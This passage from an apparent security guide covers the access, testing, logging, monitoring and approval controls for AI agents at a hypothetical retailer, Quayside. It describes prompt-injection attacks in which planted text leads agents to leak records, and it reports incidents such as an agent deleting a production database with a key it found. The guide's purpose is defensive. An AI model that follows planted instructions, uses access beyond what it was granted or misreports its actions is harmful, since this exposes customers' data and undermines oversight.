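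Willison proposed a similar division in 2023, called the "dual LLM pattern". Later research systems keep the content available without showing it to the model that chooses the actions. FIDES, as Shah and Kathrotia describe it, labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and hides sensitive tool results behind variables that the model can pass to a tool without reading their contents. RTBAS, which uses models to track which data influenced each step, prevented all targeted attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing slightly fewer tasks. CaMeL works out the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so untrusted data can't change it. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful.

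Trust labels can become too restrictive when an agent summarises its work. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one stranger's message makes the whole summary untrusted, and the agent may be unable to use its own notes. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

The same methods could help with the data agent, whose warehouse contains text that customers wrote. When an analyst asks why returns rose last month, the agent could write the query from the question and receive only numbers and fixed categories. A reading agent without tools would sort the customers' comments into those categories. If the analyst wants to see the comments, the data agent could pass them to the screen as a variable, without reading them. The screen would have to show them as plain text, with no working links or images. The analyst could still be misled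 by anything a customer had planted in the comments.

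## Testing the restrictions, watching the agents and withdrawing access

Quayside's order service should return only the history of the customer on the open ticket, but a programmer could have left an exception to this restriction, or an update could have removed it. Quayside can test for this by creating two fictional customers, opening a ticket as the first and trying to obtain the second one's address.

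### Testing with marked records

The second customer's record is a honeytoken, a false record that nobody has a legitimate reason to read. If its contents turn up anywhere else, something has read it that shouldn't have. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea and lists his four kinds of honeytoken: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. Quayside could plant an invented customer, a restricted wiki page, a false row in the payments table and a password that opens nothing. The test then has five steps:

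1. Give each data store its own marker, such as a street name that exists nowhere else, so that a leak shows which store it came from.
2. List the markers that each agent may read and those it must never read.
3. Submit test content through every channel that outsiders use, from accounts that Quayside controls. For the ticket agent, these include email, attachments, the chatbot and listing titles.
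4. Search every exit for the markers, along with the agent's notes and its messages to other agents.
5. Check each store's access log, in case the agent read a marker without releasing it.

The test content should include a request for something the rules forbid, such as including the second customer's address in a reply to the first. Nobody is harmed if the agent complies, because Quayside invented both customers.

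The marker has to be in the words of the record. Some honeytokens are documents that contact a server when opened. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that this fails when a service strips out active content, which typically happens before a language model reads a document. Marks that depend on a file's format usually disappear when somebody copies the plain text.

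An agent may also paraphrase or encode what it read. An invented name or number is more likely to survive this than an unusual sentence. The search should include encoded and partial versions of each marker, and it should combine all the replies to one person, since *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) cites research in which a series of harmless-looking exchanges together revealed company secrets. Before the test, Quayside should send a marker through each exit to confirm that the search finds it.

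If no marker appears in a reply, either the order service refused the request or the model never made it. A tester can tell which from the access log. The tester can also check the order service without the model, by sending it the forbidden request with the agent's credential. Ordinary code normally gives the same answer to the same request, so a few dozen varied requests, including malformed ones, can test it well. A model's behaviour varies between attempts, so testing it takes many more attempts and some statistics.

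### What a clean result proves

Suppose Quayside makes 300 independent attempts to get a marker out of the ticket agent, and all of them fail. If each attempt had probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

Any higher success rate would have produced at least one leak in more than 95% of such tests. When no attempt succeeds, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Once Quayside fixes the cause, it has to start counting again, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

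At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times still succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that 100 attacks at that rate succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the last figure at 5%, Quayside needs nearly 60 clean tests for every attack it expects to face. The tests also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. If Quayside sends each of ten messages 30 times, and every copy of a message gets the same result, it has really made ten attempts and the upper limit is 26%.

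Even these figures are optimistic, because real attackers read the agent's replies and change their approach. Suppose 1% of Quayside's test messages use a style that works half the time, and the others never work. The average success rate is then 0.5%, and Quayside has a 22% chance of seeing no leaks in 300 tests. An attacker who discovers that style needs only two attempts on average. Some of Quayside's testers should therefore revise their messages after each failure, as the attacking model did in Mellafe Zuvic's test of ScopeGate. For these testers, the number of attempts before the first success is more informative than an average rate.

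A test result also applies only to the combination of model and harness that Quayside tested. Shah and Kathrotia use "harness" to mean the software that runs between a model's calls, and they cite a coding benchmark on which changing the harness around one model altered its score by more than the gap between the top thirty entries. Quayside should repeat its tests after changing the model or the harness, and the test report should describe the agent's tools, memory and method of shortening long conversations.

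Even if 6,000 test attacks all failed, that wouldn't justify giving the ticket agent access to a million order histories, because an attacker who found a method the testers had missed would put every customer's address at risk. If the agent could access only the order history of the customer on the ticket, the same method would usually expose only the attacker's own orders.

### What to log

When a marker leaks, an investigator has to work out how. Shah and Kathrotia argued in November 2026 that the usual logs of prompts and tool calls omit much of the evidence. They want the harness to log each time information moves between an agent's context, session history, memory and outside systems. These "state transfers" include reading a message, saving a note, calling a tool and handing work to another agent.

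A record based on their format might look like this for one order lookup at Quayside:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Customer 20417, through ticket 88310 | On whose behalf the agent was working |
| Agent | Ticket agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Whether a recent change might explain the behaviour |
| Task | Answer ticket 88310 | Whether the call belonged to the job |
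| Content read | The ticket and two earlier notes, with the author of each | Which text could have prompted the call |
| Call | Look up the orders of customer 20417, at 14:02 | What the agent requested |
| Authority | The credential for ticket 88310 | Who or what permitted the request |
| Result | Allowed; three orders returned | What data entered the agent's context |
| Hand-off | The customer's message went to the translation agent, with no tools; a translation came back | Whether another agent was involved |

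The "content read" field matters most when somebody has planted an instruction. Suppose the ticket agent saves a stranger's instruction in its notes and follows it six weeks later while answering another customer. An investigator with only a log of tool calls would see just an odd reply to that customer. If the harness also recorded the source of each note, the investigator could trace the reply through the note to the stranger's ticket. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original text for as long as any memory derived from it, which is 90 days for the ticket agent's notes.

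Shah and Kathrotia compared their logging format with simpler logs in 240 staged runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults, and their full format revealed 118. Neither produced a false alarm. Records based on a common industry standard, OpenTelemetry, revealed 28 of the faults and wrongly flagged 35% of the normal runs. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their format was designed to capture, so the result doesn't reliably predict how well it would work in a real company. But the test shows that investigators can't recover information that nobody recorded. When they removed the links between pieces of content from their format, the share of faults they could trace to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

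When a long task outgrows the agent's context and the harness replaces older text with a summary, the log should also record the context before and after. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If the ticket agent later breaks a rule, this record will show whether the rule was still in its context.

The harness has to write these records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record should include a code calculated from the previous one, so that a later edit or deletion leaves codes that don't match. These codes don't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole log, even if the agent can't write to it. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an agent could act through a channel that nobody logs, or an attacker could flood the log with events.

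Storage demands are comparatively small. The records averaged 524 bytes, so 2,000 tickets a day with 20 transfers each would produce about 21 megabytes a day, excluding the full text of what the agent read.

The full text is a bigger problem, since it can include customers' addresses, private messages and any password pasted into a ticket. A store of the text from all five agents would be one of the most valuable targets at Quayside. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the text encrypted or under strict access control, and replacing fixed identifiers in the main log with keyed hashes, which can be matched to a customer only with a secret key. An ordinary hash of a customer number wouldn't be enough, because a thief could calculate the hashes for all one million customers and compare them with those in the log.

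Quayside's log agent shouldn't be able to read this store either, because it would then see everything the other agents had read, including instructions that outsiders had planted in tickets.

### Alerts that suit agents

Quayside needs alerts for unusual volume to catch stolen credentials, but these can miss a planted instruction that causes only one extra lookup. Alerts that compare an action with the agent's current task have a better chance of catching it. Quayside could raise an alert when:

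- any identity reads a marked record outside a test;
- an agent opens a customer's record without a task that concerns that customer;
- a service refuses several calls from an agent during one task;
- an agent uses one human approval for more than one action;
- somebody uses an agent's credential from a machine that the agent doesn't run on;
- an agent sends data to a new destination.

The alert for marked records should produce few false alarms, although Quayside has to exempt backups and the program that builds the search index. The alert for reused approvals detects a fault that can occur without an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia explain that an agent may repeat an approved action when it retries a task or resumes after a crash. Quayside's access agent could renew a contractor's access this way after the approved period ends.

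Alerts don't help if staff can't keep up with them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that applied general rules to existing records of agents' work. The rules caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the records lacked approvals and times. At that rate, 2,000 harmless tickets a day would produce 586 false alarms. Good records therefore help keep alerts accurate, and they help investigators later.

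An alert that data is leaving a system can work quickly if someone is ready to respond. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, noticed data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network, began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and stopped all related tests.

A person may still be too slow to stop an agent. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* describes how a coding agent at PocketOS hit a credential error in a test environment in April 2026. It found an unrelated key and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Quayside should let software suspend a session automatically after the most serious alerts. For ordinary alerts about a ticket, the software should suspend only the session handling that ticket, because otherwise an attacker could shut down the whole support desk by triggering alerts.

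Limiting how fast an agent can read records reduces the damage a thief can do before someone responds to an alert. If the data agent can return at most 200 customers' records an hour, a thief can get no more than 4,800 in a day. WorkOS had no such limit on its internal tool and took five days to notice the intruder.

### Late detection and access that outlasts the task

Most companies probably learn about unwanted access after it has happened. Delinea (2026), which sells identity-security software, announced in September that 87% of organisations in its survey reported an AI tool accessing sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year. According to Clubic, Delinea surveyed 2,254 IT and security managers and 2,250 other employees at companies with at least 500 staff in eight countries. About three-quarters of the managers who reported such access had confirmed it, and the rest only suspected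 it.

About 65% of the managers reported confirmed cases. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports the same percentage from a survey by the research firm EMA, but the match may be a coincidence because the surveys asked different questions. Both results depend on how well each company could see what its agents did, so a company with poor logs might report no problems.

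Delinea's questions about procedures are more useful, because a manager can check the answers. Only 19% of organisations noticed the most recent case as it happened, and Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that many of the others took a day or longer. Forty-two percent of managers said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ends, and only 36% could always trace access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it. Delinea sells products for these problems, so it benefits from alarming results, but the answers fit what happened at Klue and WorkOS.

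Almost every manager in the survey (99.7%) said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI may use, so an auditor will learn very little by asking to see the policy. It's better to pick ten finished tasks and check whether the agent's credential for each one still works.

Companies have similar trouble with other kinds of software. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, found that 68% of organisations detect attacks on identities within 24 hours but only 55% contain them in that time. It also found that 92% fail to replace the credentials of software identities every 90 days, so a stolen credential may work for months.

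### The NCSC's interim advice

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on monitoring and stopping agents, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's advice, which is mainly for organisations whose agents work with considerable autonomy. These organisations should be able to examine an agent's activity in near real time and afterwards, using its transcripts along with access logs and network traffic. They should protect the logs and, if they can, make them impossible to alter. Security staff should monitor agents much as they monitor human users. The NCSC also suggests running new agents during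 office hours at first, when more people can watch them. Quayside could follow this advice by letting its ticket agent answer customers overnight only after several weeks of supervised daytime work.

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so the advice includes ways to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across several computers, so switching off one server may not stop them. OpenAI told Axios that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

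Quayside's agents are simpler, but by the time the data agent is shut down, a request to it may already have started a query in the warehouse or a job in the charting agent. Quayside should rehearse a shutdown and measure the time from the shutdown order to the agent's last action in any system. Even a fast shutdown can't undo a leak, and Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in August that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

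### Reviewing access

The inventory record gives a reviewer each agent's permissions, owner and end date. A quarterly review is reasonable for top-tier agents, with a yearly one for the rest, as well as a review after any major change. At each review, Quayside should:

1. check that the owner still works there and still needs the agent;
2. remove permissions that the agent hasn't used, after allowing for rare tasks;
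3. confirm that expired credentials no longer work;
4. repeat the tests with marked records;
5. retest every problem from the previous review.

Companies often leave known access problems unfixed. In October, Delinea (2026) published a separate survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK. Of these, 95% were confident that their access controls would satisfy an external auditor, but 26% had findings that recurred in consecutive years and 25% had findings that stayed open for three years or more. The findings concerned access to business applications in general, not only agents. Some organisations also had agents that kept running after the person who deployed them left.

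An auditor should retest findings marked "closed". For example, if the last review found that the ticket agent could call the data agent, the auditor should try that call again with the ticket agent's current credential.

### When an agent is suspected

Suppose a marked address appears in a reply from the ticket agent. Quayside should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the sessions.** Revoking the credential first may leave the agent running, because an active session can outlast it. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the session. Quayside should freeze the agent's program where possible, because deleting it would destroy the context that investigators need. It should also stop any helper agents and cancel automatic retries.

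2. **Revoke the credentials.** These include the agent's own key, any tokens that somebody obtained with it, and every other credential that the agent could read. If a supplier stores the key, Quayside should cancel it at the order service instead of waiting for the supplier to delete its copy. It shouldn't issue a replacement until it knows how the attacker got in, or the attacker may take that one too.

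3. **Check the memory.** Quayside should lock the agent's notes, copy them for the investigation, and remove any that came from the suspicious ticket or from later work that relied on it. The server running the model may also hold saved calculations from the old session. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which these changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text behind them was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the saved calculations fixed every case, so the agent should restart in a completely new session.

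4. **Trace what the agent read.** Investigators should list every record that entered its context after the suspicious text, then follow each hand-off and exit to see where the data could have gone. They also need to reverse the agent's other actions, such as links it sent or access it granted. If the log doesn't show what the agent read, Quayside has to assume that it read everything its credential allowed. For the ticket agent, that would be one customer's orders under the new rules, or a million customers' orders under the old ones.

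## Weighing restrictions against usefulness

If Quayside limits its ticket agent to the customer on the open ticket, the agent can't help a woman who asks about a present her brother ordered, because the order is in his account. Most restrictions make an agent less useful in some such way. An auditor who recommends one should estimate how much usefulness will be lost, because a company that later finds the loss too great will probably drop the restriction.

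| Cost | How Quayside can measure it |
|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | Run the rule for two weeks without enforcing it, record what it would have refused, and have staff judge a sample |
| Waiting | Time from request to result, for a typical request and for the slowest 5% |
| Staff time spent approving | Number of approvals multiplied by the average time for each |
| Engineering work | Hours spent writing the rules and later correcting them |
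| Staff who go round the rules | New API tokens, shared logins, "always allow" settings, and traffic to outside AI services |

The trial run is important because benchmarks don't reliably predict refusals in real use. Agents restricted by Progent completed about as many benchmark tasks as unrestricted ones, but Quayside's customers may send more unusual requests than the benchmarks include.

Workarounds are easy to miss because they make the other figures look better. An employee who gives up on the data agent and pastes customer records into an outside chatbot no longer adds to the refusal count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of its coding agent's users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your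 Files* (2026), 80 of 290 incident reports involved users who had let an agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Useful access and emergencies

A restriction barely reduces an agent's usefulness if it removes access that the agent doesn't need. The ticket agent gains almost nothing from the order histories of customers who haven't written in. But the log agent is most useful when it can search across team boundaries. Suppose payments fail because a certificate has expired on the login service, which another team runs. An agent that can read only the payments team's logs would find thousands of timeouts but not their cause. This loss is easy to miss in average figures, because the restriction might cause no trouble for months and then prolong a serious outage.

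Companies often justify standing access by arguing that a few powerful accounts must be ready for immediate use in an outage. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) describes this argument but objects that the attacker in a breach at Microsoft used just such an account. It recommends "break-glass" accounts instead, which have no standing permissions and can only request temporary access. Several people have to approve the request, and using the account alerts the security team at once.

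The agent shouldn't be able to declare the emergency itself, because planted text could lead it to declare a false one. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives agents no access to emergency credentials. A production system described in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) prevents agents from starting the approval process for high-risk changes. It also checks that each action belongs to an open incident and falls within a time window. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) limits emergency access to the smallest set of health records relevant to the emergency.

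Quayside could combine these rules. When an on-call engineer opens an incident, ordinary software would give the log agent access to every service's recent logs for four hours and alert the security team. One engineer's approval is enough for reading logs, because waiting for a second engineer at three in the morning would delay the investigation. Changing a live system should require approval from two engineers.

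### Approval by people

At 30 seconds each, 2,000 approvals a day take 16 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than two people's full-time work. The actual time depends on how carefully people review each request.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

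| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Time for 2,000 at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 9.1 hours |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 13.0 hours |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 21.4 hours |
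| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 18.4 hours |

So 30 seconds is about right for a reviewer who gets enough evidence and reads it. Most of the improvement came from providing the evidence. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has an interval that includes zero. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month would probably be less alert.

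Anthropic's study provides the best recent evidence on inattention. It hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds per approval, Quayside's reviewers would reach 50 in the first 25 minutes of the day. Anthropic also tested an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 89% of them.

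Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Still, neither point easily explains such a large gap. Anthropic's other figure, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, is weaker evidence because most prompts concern safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which may mean they read plans more carefully, or just that they wanted the work done differently.

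Letting people write their own permission rules in advance may not help them block an agent's excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of the excessive actions, averaging about eight seconds per decision. People who first set rules for four categories of action blocked only 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

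The comparison is imperfect because Yan added people to the second group after random assignment had ended, but it gives Quayside a reason not to leave these rules to individual employees. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies say that a system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval.

Approval works best for a small number of important actions. The access agent might propose ten grants a day, few enough for each to go to an approver who knows the contractor and can spend five minutes on it. But cutting prompts helps only if the right ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated a payment agent that asked for approval only about amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without approval. Splitting a payment into small pieces always worked until the policy also limited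 the total.

Approval is also redundant where code already blocks the action. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated an agent with strict checks on its tool calls and found that adding approval for severe actions made no difference. Reviewing permitted actions that untrusted content had influenced reduced successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%. This required 0.57 reviews per harmless task, so 2,000 tickets a day would need 1,140 reviews, taking 9.5 hours. The simulation relied on an assumed level of reviewer performance, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

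A program that tracks where data came from can do much of this work. Hossain and colleagues built one that blocks an action if it would break the user's restriction or if the evidence is incomplete. With one model, it cut attack runs that caused harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. But when the program had only partial records of the agent's activity, blocking every uncertain case reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. A company with poor logs would therefore have to block more legitimate work or send the uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

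*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey by Michael and Roesner, found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely control. An auditor should find out who at the company can change that reviewer's rules. The company also shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a permanent permission, because they may only show that the person approving was busy. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that their scrutiny varied with trust and time pressure.

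### One decision in numbers

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose limiting the ticket agent to one customer at a time wrongly refuses 20 requests a day, and a member of staff spends 15 minutes on each. Over 250 working days that takes 1,250 hours, which costs $100,000 at $80 an hour. If a leak of every order history would cost $10 million, the limit pays for itself once it reduces the yearly chance of such a leak by

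$$\Delta p = \frac{n \times m \times d \times w}{60 \times L} = \frac{20 \times 15 \times 250 \times 80}{60 \times 10{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

or one percentage point. Here $n$ is the number of wrong refusals a day, $m$ the minutes each takes, $d$ the working days in a year, $w$ the hourly cost of staff and $L$ the cost of the leak.

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the reduction needed to break even.

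| Input | Original value | A change that favours the limit | A change that counts against it | How well Quayside knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals a day | 20 | 5: 0.25 points | 100: 5 points | Well, after a trial |
| Minutes for each | 15 | 5: 0.33 points | 60: 4 points | Well, after a trial |
| Hourly cost | $80 | $40: 0.5 points | $120: 1.5 points | Well |
| Days a year | 250 | 200: 0.8 points | 365: 1.46 points | Exactly |
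| Cost of a full leak | $10 million | $100 million: 0.1 points | $1 million: 10 points | Poorly |

The formula omits engineering costs, but including them changes the result little. If the limit costs $60,000 to build and lasts three years, it adds $20,000 a year and raises the threshold to 1.2 points.

The cost of a leak is hard to estimate because it depends on fines, lawsuits and how many customers leave. The chance of a leak is even harder to estimate. Known thefts show that such leaks happen, but nobody has counted the companies with similar agents that lost nothing.

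Quayside can avoid part of this problem because the limit removes almost the entire chance of a full leak through this agent. With the limit in force, a thief who stole the agent's key could read at most 0.15% of the order histories at a time. Quayside therefore only has to decide whether the yearly chance of a full leak through the agent would be more than about 1% without the limit. A lower figure would be hard to defend confidently, because any stranger can write to the agent and its key opens a million order histories.

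Quayside can also make the limit cause fewer wrong refusals. If 15 of the 20 wrong refusals concern presents, the order service could return the record of a single order to anyone who gives its number and delivery postcode. Five wrong refusals a day would remain, and the threshold would fall to a quarter of a point.

Having a person approve all 2,000 replies would cost about $333,000 a year, more than three times as much as the limit, and would protect Quayside less. If reviewers approved 24% of malicious replies, as they did with the best display in the experiment, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one through, unless an early refusal led somebody to block the sender.

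By contrast, restricting the log agent to one team's logs could cost more than it saves. Suppose the restriction would lengthen ten outages a year by an hour each, at $50,000 an hour, and a leak of the logs would cost $2 million. To justify the $500,000 yearly cost, the restriction would have to reduce the yearly chance of a leak by 25 percentage points, which is implausible. Granting wider access only during incidents would avoid most of that cost and keep the agent's access narrow for the rest of the year.

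### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a compromise between broad and narrow permissions. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. Larger and riskier increases use more of the agent's budget, which refills over time. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions at once.

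Access budgets are older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed risk tokens that intelligence staff would spend to read documents. Researchers later worried that such budgets would burden people with constant small decisions. An agent can compare how many tokens its options would use before every action without getting tired, but it has no natural reason to save them.

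The cost per minute of the extra permissions is

$$\rho = s \times \sum_g h_g\, w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the power of permission $g$. In the example that Parkinson and colleagues give, permission to read counts as 1 and permission to write as 3, while permission to change settings or other people's access counts as 9. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier $s$ depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, which here is all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It is 1.5 if the session has one of them and 3 if it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it.

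Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes the agent has found the fault and requests write access, which raises the rate to about 14 units a minute. It finishes in another six minutes and gives up both permissions, having used 93 units in total. Requesting both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

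In a second task, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, each using more of its budget than the last, until too little is left for a ninth. The system combines the agent's next requests into one question for the owner. It also refuses the agent's attempts to publish, because the session already contains untrusted input and private data.

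These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour visible. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the system with real agents, and they list as an open question whether an agent would choose cheaper actions when it can see the prices. The earlier experiment with privilege labels suggests that models respond to such information to some extent. The hard limits don't depend on how agents respond to prices, but they do require every route to the data to go through the program that issues permissions, which an agent could bypass with a password found in a log.

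Three problems would arise at Quayside:

- The ticket agent needs all three properties of the forbidden combination, so the system would refuse it. Quayside would have to separate the agent that reads from the agent that acts, or have the owner approve exceptions.
- The budget could run out during an outage. The log agent reads outsiders' text and personal data, so its multiplier is 3. If it requested the logs of 20 more services at once, they would cost 60 units a minute. With the example's budget of 600 units and refill of 5 a minute, it would lose access after about 11 minutes unless the owner approved more.
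- The price of reading doesn't rise with the amount of data. If Quayside treats all the order histories as one resource, a single cheap lease opens a million of them. It would have to price each customer's history separately to limit bulk copying.

Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits how long an agent holds access but not how much harm it does, since a leak can take seconds. The proposal seems best suited to agents whose needs change during a task, like the log agent. A fixed limit is simpler for the ticket agent, which needs the same few permissions every time.

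### Low-risk tasks or broad access

ASD's ACSC and its partners set a cautious rule that agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want companies to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The best argument for this is that a company that waits a year loses a year's savings, while one that moves too early may do permanent harm, such as leaking its customers' addresses. The agencies also consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" because of gaps in current evaluation methods, so a company can't rely on testing to rule out that harm.

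Supporters of broad access can reply that much of an agent's value depends on reading sensitive data. A data agent that can read only public figures can't explain why refunds rose last month. Employees would still need the answer, so some would export the records to an outside tool that doesn't check their permissions or keep a log. An agent that uses each employee's own permissions shows them only records they could already open.

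Software can also check each request more closely than companies usually check their staff. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes an internal sales agent that tries to open a confidential strategy document. The agent and the employee using it both pass the identity checks, but a further check compares the document with the employee's work, finds that only the strategy and finance teams normally read it, and requires more proof before allowing access. In more serious cases, the system can suspend some or all of the user's access until the security team has interviewed them.

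Strict identity rules are hard to achieve, though. Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions. Even strict rules don't stop planted instructions, as the ServiceNow test showed. Checking requests against the employee's usual work would help if the instructions asked for something unusual, but few requests would look unusual for an analyst who reads the whole warehouse.

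The cautious rule has a practical weakness too, since it gives a company little help in deciding which exceptions are reasonable.

The cautious view is more convincing for the ticket agent, because it takes instructions from strangers, no employee's permissions limit it, and it can do nearly all its work with one customer's data. Broad access is defensible for the data agent if the warehouse enforces each employee's permissions, the model that writes the queries never sees text from customers, and answers go only to the person who asked. If Quayside can't meet those conditions yet, it should give the data agent tables of totals and have analysts handle questions about individual customers.
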